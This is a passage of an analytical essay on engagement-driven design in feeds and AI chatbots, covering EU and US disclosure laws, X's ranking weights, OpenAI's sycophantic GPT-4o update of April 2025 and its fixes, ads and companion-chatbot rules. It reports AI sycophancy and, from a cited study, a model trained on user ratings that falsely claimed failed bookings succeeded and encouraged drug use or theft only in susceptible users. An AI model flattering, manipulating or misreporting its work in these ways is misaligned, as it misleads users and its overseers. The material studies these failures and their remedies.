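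Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the DSA required X to assess it. Her argument concerns image generation, but X also uses Grok to predict whether posts break its rules, so X cannot properly assess how it filters and ranks posts in its feeds if its report leaves Grok out. TikTok, by contrast, named the risk in its report but, in the Commission's view, didn't analyse it.

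A report could pass an audit and still be of little use to outsiders. Article 42 does not require a company to publish its launch metrics or experiment results. Readers learn little from a statement like "we adjusted our recommender to reduce harmful content" without the size of the adjustment and what happened afterwards.

The DSA also doesn't require companies to publish how many people use the feed without profiling. The best available guide is Twitter's estimate from 2022, before the duty applied, that few users had opted out of its algorithmic feed. Uptake probably depends a great deal on how a platform offers the choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its alternative feeds easier to find, and to stop Facebook and Instagram from returning Dutch users to the personalized feed when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal. Users who have to repeat the choice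 every day will often forget, so low uptake would then be weak evidence of what people want.

### From disclosure to rules about design

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, one of two newer proposals that would regulate the product directly. It would forbid platforms to recommend content to children solely on the basis of engagement signals. Officials told reporters that their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Its weak point is the word "solely". A platform could avoid the ban by adding predicted survey answers with a tiny weight, which would hardly change its ranking. To prevent this, a regulator would need to see the weights or test the feed.

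The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, covers consumers of all ages. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, it would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and, for the first time, bring features designed to maximize engagement directly under EU consumer law. Users could switch off endless scrolling and autoplay. Companies could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission would gain direct powers to investigate large cross-border cases, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*.

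The draft also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions from unfair influence, so a design that manipulates people into scrolling on could break the law even if they buy nothing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The draft would let the Commission extend the list of banned digital practices later. Sibony and colleagues want that power to cover offline practices too.

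Several members of the European Parliament object that the draft offers only an off switch. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak calls this a "historic mistake", and the Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user asks for them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Instagram's experience with like counts supports them, because hiding the counts by default reached far more people than offering an optional switch, although most users reversed the default. The Social Democrats also want unpersonalized recommendations by default, which would affect ranking far more than a scrolling switch would. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text.

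### Disclosure in the United States

Minnesota has the American law closest to full metric transparency. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which passed in 2024 and took effect in July 2025, requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and to publish usage statistics for light, typical and very heavy users. The breakdown is useful because an average can hide the heaviest users. If 99 people spend half an hour a day on an app and one spends ten hours, the average is only 36 minutes.

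The Minnesota law also covers product experiments on 1,000 or more account holders. Platforms must describe each experiment and its results, including how it changed users' exposure to content that they consider low-quality or that conflicts with their stated preferences. If companies complied fully, the public would learn about failed experiments as well as successful ones. Apparently nobody has measured whether the law has changed any feed or made any user better off.

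Courts may find such laws unconstitutional. California required large platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. California dropped those provisions in a 2025 settlement. Minnesota could argue that the result of an experiment is a fact rather than an opinion, but a company might reply that the state is choosing which facts companies must publish about their editorial decisions.

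Lawsuits have so far revealed more experimental results than disclosure laws have. The measured effect of TikTok's 60-minute limit became public through Kentucky's case, and the DSA would not have required any report to include it. But plaintiffs select the documents that help them, and a settlement can prevent further disclosures. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* notes that the states accused Meta of concealing internal research on harms. The August 2026 settlement ended the trial at which more of that research might have become public.

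### What X's code releases allow

X's releases are the fullest voluntary disclosure by a large platform. Unlike a list of main parameters, they let outsiders compare the value assigned to different reactions, track changes in the weights, and test other formulas on real posts, as Li and Gao did.

The weights are still easy to misread. X gives copying a link 40 times the weight of a like, but the influence of each action also depends on its predicted probability.

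| Predicted chance of a like | Predicted chance of a copied link | Points from the like | Points from the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The like contributes more in the first row, while the copied link contributes four times as much as the like in the second. Analysts with only the weights cannot tell which row is typical. X could settle the question by publishing each signal's average contribution to the scores of the posts it shows. Those averages would reveal nothing about individual users and little that a manipulator couldn't already learn from the weights.

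Article 40 lets the Commission demand data and an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. The Commission could use this power to examine what X left out of the release and check whether X runs the published code. The code alone wouldn't show which changes X tested and rejected, or how those tests affected the people in them.

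## What chatbot developers have changed since 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is the best-documented case of an AI assistant going wrong because its developer trained it on user approval. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, and journalists later interviewed the employees involved.

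### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The result depends on the signals' relative weights, as it does in a feed's value function. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

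Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 if either new signal is added, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 if both are. A company that tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

The new version of ChatGPT validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". Fortune pointed out that flattering users was already against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

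OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The model looked good in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

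Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and has since called that the wrong decision. If the employees are right, OpenAI's existing testing was enough to find the fault, but the company needed a rule that allowed the testers to stop a launch.

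The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each chat, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. But the version it restored, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

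In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people tire of flattery. But the GPT‑4o update had raised daily return visits in testing, so it might also have passed a longer test that measured success by how often people came back.

### Changes to the training signals

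Besides thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users these pairs side by side millions of times a day, and employees called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

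OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. This is a change to the objective, like Facebook's decision to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction. Facebook's documents revealed the old and new weights, but OpenAI has apparently published neither for its feedback signals.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5, released in August 2025, with the latest GPT-4o. On prompts chosen to elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5's conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. OpenAI designed and graded these tests itself. A model can also learn to avoid the obvious flattery that a test detects while still agreeing too readily in subtler ways.

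User approval still influences ChatGPT through the router introduced with GPT-5, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router on measured correctness, but also on which responses people prefer and when they switch models.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers or rating the model's answers. The results below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The second and fourth columns compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, and the third compares it with GPT-4o.

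| Subject | Faulty responses in real use | Faulty responses, rated by clinicians | Compliant responses in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | −65% | −39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About −80% | −42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' ratings deserve the most weight, because the automated tests grade answers against guides to good and bad responses that OpenAI wrote and also uses to train the model. In the automated test of emotional reliance, the failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, but clinicians found only 42% fewer faulty answers. The two tests used different conversations and different older models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if the model had learned the guides better than it had learned what clinicians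 want. The clinicians reached the same verdict as each other on 71 to 77% of answers, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen verdicts at random.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors could distort these estimates. If one message in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, and a detector caught all of those messages but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, only about one in 11 flagged messages would actually show signs of psychosis.

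Outside tests support the claim that ChatGPT handles crises better. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the campaign group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 detected mental health problems better and gave advice suited to the condition, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Neither test measured how often the model flatters someone who asks about a business plan or a quarrel with a friend, so neither can confirm the 69% and 75% reductions.

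### Changes to the launch tests

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Sycophancy tests had been feasible since at least 2022, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude assistant, developed one.

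In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the new tests and compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. The company then included both subjects in its safety review of GPT-5.1, which it released in November.

Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI runs the tests, but not what result would stop a release. The most convincing evidence would be a model that users preferred in an A/B test and that OpenAI held back because it was sycophantic. The company has apparently never reported such a case. According to the report that Low reproduces, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to improve it, but nothing in the report indicates that their worries concerned sycophancy.

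### Routing, reminders and age checks

Several other measures leave the trained model unchanged. In September 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls and a system that would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT switches models temporarily and message by message.

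Routing one message at a time may miss a danger that only becomes clear over many messages, the weakness the Stanford psychiatrists had found. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize such dangers in conversations about self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI reports that in internal tests of everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. The company therefore seems to lose little by using them, but the test doesn't measure whether they protect anyone.

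ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. Each reminder is a question about whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI has apparently not published how the reminders affect use. TikTok's passcode prompt for teenagers is a stronger obstacle, and it barely reduced their use of the app.

Some evidence supports focusing on heavy users. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But loneliness or distress may lead people to use a chatbot more, in which case a reminder would reduce their use without treating the cause.

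Parents can receive alerts if their child appears to be planning self-harm. For teenagers whose parents haven't set up parental controls, OpenAI relies on predicting users' ages and moves those it judges to be under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) described the plan in October 2025, and the system was running in most markets by January 2026.

Any system that predicts whether users are under 18 will miss some minors and misclassify some adults. If 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults, it would miss 10 minors and restrict 45 adults to the protected version, where they would make up a third of users. OpenAI's announcement of its age-prediction rollout did not include error rates.

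### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Many found GPT-5 cold, and one told Altman that the upgrade had killed off a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that people without delusions can also form strong bonds with a model, and recommended that companies give at least several months' notice before withdrawing one.

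OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), who reported on the protests, wrote that about 100,000 people were affected. The percentage understates demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

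The protests suggest that asking people what they want may not fix approval-based training. These users had time to reflect, and many still asked for the model that OpenAI considered too agreeable. Some may have valued its warmth or its help with creative writing rather than its habit of agreeing with them. OpenAI has tried to separate these qualities by letting people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. But making a model much warmer might also make it more agreeable. OpenAI would have to test for this at each setting, and it has apparently published no such results.

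### Growth targets and advertising

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. The statement rejects time spent as a goal but keeps retention as a measure, although someone might return every evening because ChatGPT praised them.

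Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and ordered improvements to ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). His example of success was topping LM Arena. He had seen GPT-4o produce what one employee called a "wow" increase in daily users, and he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of these signals and could now benefit from their popularity.

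OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. None of this contradicts the August statement, since a company can pursue daily visits and win side-by-side comparisons without measuring minutes of use. But it means that a signal that helped cause the April failure was still a training priority eight months later. Protection now depends on how much weight OpenAI gives that signal and how strictly it applies the new launch tests, and outsiders know little about either.

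The December memo also postponed work on advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), but OpenAI began showing ads to adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that ads will not influence answers and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". It labels the ads, places them below the answers, and chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads. It does not show them to people it believes are under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics.

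OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the ads had no impact on measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures and did not explain how OpenAI measures trust. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how people could trust a model's accuracy if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models to do this, and the objection is hypothetical so far.

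Even if ads never change its chatbot's answers, a developer can still earn more from longer conversations. If ads appear beside a fixed share of answers, 10% more messages bring 10% more ads. A manager choosing between two models would then have a financial reason to prefer the one that keeps people talking, for example by ending every answer with a question.

One recent change goes against that incentive. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default model OpenAI introduced in May 2026 asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice. People probably send fewer messages as a result. The model also draws more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. In its account of the April 2025 failure, OpenAI said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Users can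 now see some of the remembered material behind an answer and delete or correct outdated memories.

Competitors have taken different positions on advertising. Quartz reports that Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads, while Google is testing them in its AI search results and has signalled that it will eventually add them to its Gemini assistant. Microsoft's Copilot has carried sponsored content from the start. Perplexity, an AI search company, was among the first to show ads but has begun to withdraw them because its executives fear that users will "start doubting everything".

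### Companion chatbots and the law

Companies that offer chatbots as friends or characters have mostly restricted who can use them. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or famous personalities, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. These steps reduce young people's exposure but don't change what the developers reward in training.

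Laws on companion chatbots go further in some places. China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026, but the table describes the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025.

| Law | Reminders | Crises | Limits on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Tell all users at the start, and every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a person | Have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | None |
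| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Have and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Measures to keep sexually explicit material from known minors |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use | Have a person take over the conversation if a user expresses a clear intention to attempt suicide | No design goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or causing addiction |

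The American reminders will reach few people. Someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every night would never see the three-hour message, and people who do see it can keep talking. An early version of California's bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. That provision addressed the training objective much more directly, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

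The two American laws also differ in who can enforce them. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, it will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that detection has improved or that more users are in distress, so the reports won't show whether the law works. Apparently nobody has yet measured how any of the three sets of rules affects users.

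China's draft is the only one of the three that addresses what a company is trying to achieve. A regulator would struggle to enforce such a ban by examining only the product, because a developer can cause dependence unintentionally by training on the answers people like best.

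## Applying recommender remedies to assistants trained on user feedback

A developer that no longer wants to reward whatever answers people like best could borrow from the remedies for feeds and reward ratings given later, approval from people who usually disagree with each other, or long-run outcomes. Each has a counterpart for assistants, but assistants differ from feeds in ways that make the remedies harder to apply.

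### Where the analogy breaks

A platform can demote a bad post and show another, but an assistant has no existing answers to choose from. Its developer can have it write several drafts and pick the best, but the drafts come from the same model and probably share its faults. Most remedies therefore have to be applied during training.

Conversations with chatbots are also private. X displays a community note only after it receives about ten ratings, including some from each camp. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, often the person it concerns. Outsiders could rate a copy of the conversation if the user agreed, but if it were about a quarrel, they would know only the user's side.

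The consequences of an assistant's answer mostly happen outside the app. Someone who clicks on an empty article is disappointed within seconds, but someone who takes an assistant's bad career advice may only find out it was bad a year later, and the developer may never find out. People do act on advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

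Users tell an assistant a lot about themselves. A model trained on their ratings can learn to use those details to get higher ratings.

### Manipulation learned from thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small open model that had been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and training then made the well-rated behaviour more common.

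Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give them that encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe anyone as gullible. Hypothetical approval rates for 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible, show why training produces this strategy.

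| Model's behaviour | Approval, 980 other users | Approval, 20 susceptible users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A developer who looked only at overall approval would see a small improvement in the last row and might launch it.

The obvious defences worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data, even until they made up 75% of it, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Scores on standard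 tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change.

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show that it has done so in any product. The researchers had a language model invent the susceptible users and told it to make them easily convinced. But the imperfect ratings caused the manipulation, and the researchers found similar behaviour in larger models from another developer.

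Paid raters are harder to exploit individually than users, because the model normally has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This supports OpenAI's decision to limit the influence of user feedback after its GPT-4o update, although flattery works on most people.

### What flattering answers do to people who like them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions. Those it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point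 less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Selecting for either instant ratings or predicted return visits would have favoured the version that made people less willing to reconcile. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the effect of being criticized.

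In a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. They also rated their conversations as more helpful throughout the study, so repeated use evidently did not teach them to rate flattery lower.

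In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

People do not always rate a more flattering assistant higher. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly defended a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic 8.7%. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

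A developer following these ratings would avoid the accurate version but gain little by making the ordinary one more flattering. But the two user studies had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed modest differences. They also found no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions about public policy, or on the final quality of emails they wrote with the chatbot's feedback. The harm from sycophancy may depend on the task. Flattery could encourage a person in a quarrel to wrongly blame somebody else, but it can distort little in a complaint about the wrong headphones.

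### Asking a different question, or asking later

Asking people directly whether a chatbot is sycophantic can reveal flattery that a thumbs-up misses. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow normal distributions, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. However, the researchers built these chatbots to differ in sycophancy, so subtler flattery might be harder to spot.

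Delaying the question addresses a different weakness. Someone who rates advice at the end of a chat has to predict how it will turn out, and the chat has just influenced that prediction. A model can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, which shows the rater a likely outcome first. Their shopping assistant learns as follows:

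1. The assistant describes some products to a simulated shopper, who has a requirement such as an 8K television screen.
2. The shopper buys a product or decides against it.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as the discovery that the screen isn't 8K.
4. The rater compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversation.

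The model that simulates the result does not receive what the assistant told the shopper, so the assistant can't make the simulations more favorable by exaggerating, though they may still be wrong.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people, scoring each decision −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

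| Assistant trained on | Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating once the outcome was known | Score of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The instant ratings are almost the same, so a short A/B test based on them would have given no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The result is also commercially encouraging, since honesty barely reduced immediate approval.

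Language models supplied the ratings used in training, and people only tested the result. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a television either has a given feature or doesn't. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, hindsight training reduced the model's score only from 68.5% to 66.7%. A developer could avoid simulation by asking real users a week later how the advice worked out, but many wouldn't reply, and those harmed most by the advice might have stopped using the product.

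### Approval from different groups

It is hard to collect ratings of private conversations from several groups, but many people can judge the same general rule. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website that groups participants by their voting patterns. The organizers favoured rules with support in every group and trained a model to follow them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well in language and maths.

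Polis measures support across groups by multiplying their rates of agreement, so, as in Community Notes, strong support in one group cannot make up for rejection by another. A rule with 95% agreement in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.19, while a rule with 60% in both scores 0.36.

People also seem to ask for different things when they set rules than when they rate answers. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet their own participants gave the accurate version low marks. Voting on rules may therefore help even where the groups agree. But a rule such as "be honest and kind" leaves the developer to decide what the model should do when honesty and kindness conflict.

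Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, works with specific texts instead of rules. Members of a group write down their opinions on a disputed question, and a language model drafts joint statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting procedure uses these rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. An assistant could use the same prediction step to estimate how people outside a conversation would judge its answer, but the published test concerned public questions, not private advice.

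Milli and colleagues note that developers have used bridging in AI alignment as well as on social media. The problem they found with controversial topics could take a different form in an assistant, which can't replace a question about abortion with a less divisive one but could learn to answer so vaguely that nobody objects. Commercial pressure favors personalization instead. In research that Akbulut and colleagues cite, users preferred answers from models trained on user preferences to answers from models that weren't personalized.

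### Randomized trials of chatbot use

Long-term outcomes are the hardest of the three to use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT that randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The trial did not assign how long people talked, so its finding that heavy users fared worse is only a correlation.

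The trial does show that design affects use. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Voice users were also slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the voices also increased the time people spent, so comparing users at equal time leaves out part of the voices' effect.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out, such changes may reflect trends in the whole population. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is better designed for judging a product, because it included people without a chatbot and randomly assigned something a developer controls.

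The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues varied personalization. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their survey answers, or one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, though personalization did affect how they shared information and sought advice. In an earlier two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed the model making conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

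Trials of this size can miss effects that matter across millions of users. The researchers planned theirs to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, but even large changes to a feed rarely produce effects above 0.05. Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The study corrected statistically for dropout, but it did not assign anyone to use a companion, so unhappiness may also have led people to keep using one.

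### A bad plan, judged in four ways

Suppose a user writes that she will quit her job on Friday and put all her savings into a food truck, and asks the assistant to tell her she is right. The assistant could approve, or it could be more candid by praising the idea but pointing out costs she has missed and suggesting she try it at weekends first.

In this hypothetical example, 10% of such plans are in serious trouble after a week and 70% after a year. Users rate the approving answer 5 until their plan is in trouble and 1 afterwards. They rate the candid answer 3.5 at first and 4 once they have thought about it.

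| Signal | Approving answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instant rating | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rating after a week | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Rating after a year | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Approval from risk-takers | 70% | 55% |
| Approval from cautious people | 20% | 80% |

Users rate an assistant higher for approving of their plan, whether they rate it instantly or a week later. Approval is rated lower only after more than a quarter of the plans have run into trouble. The delay before rating therefore has to suit the decision. A week might be long enough for a user asking about sending their manager an angry email.

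Cross-group approval favors the candid answer because its approval rate in the less favorable group is 55%, compared with 20% for the other answer. Much of the benefit probably comes from simply asking outsiders, who have no savings or pride at stake. Outsiders still need the right instructions, because participants in two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the endorsing answer higher even when they only imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. Cross-group approval also doesn't correct biases that both groups share, such as a liking for optimism.

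A general well-being survey would hardly detect the effect of either answer. If 1% of users ask about such a plan, and approval lowers their later well-being by half a standard deviation, the average for all users falls by 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 627,000 survey answers for each version of the assistant. If the developer surveyed only people who had asked about such plans, about 63 answers per version would be enough, but it would first have to search users' private conversations to find those people.

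### What is in use, and what critics could object to

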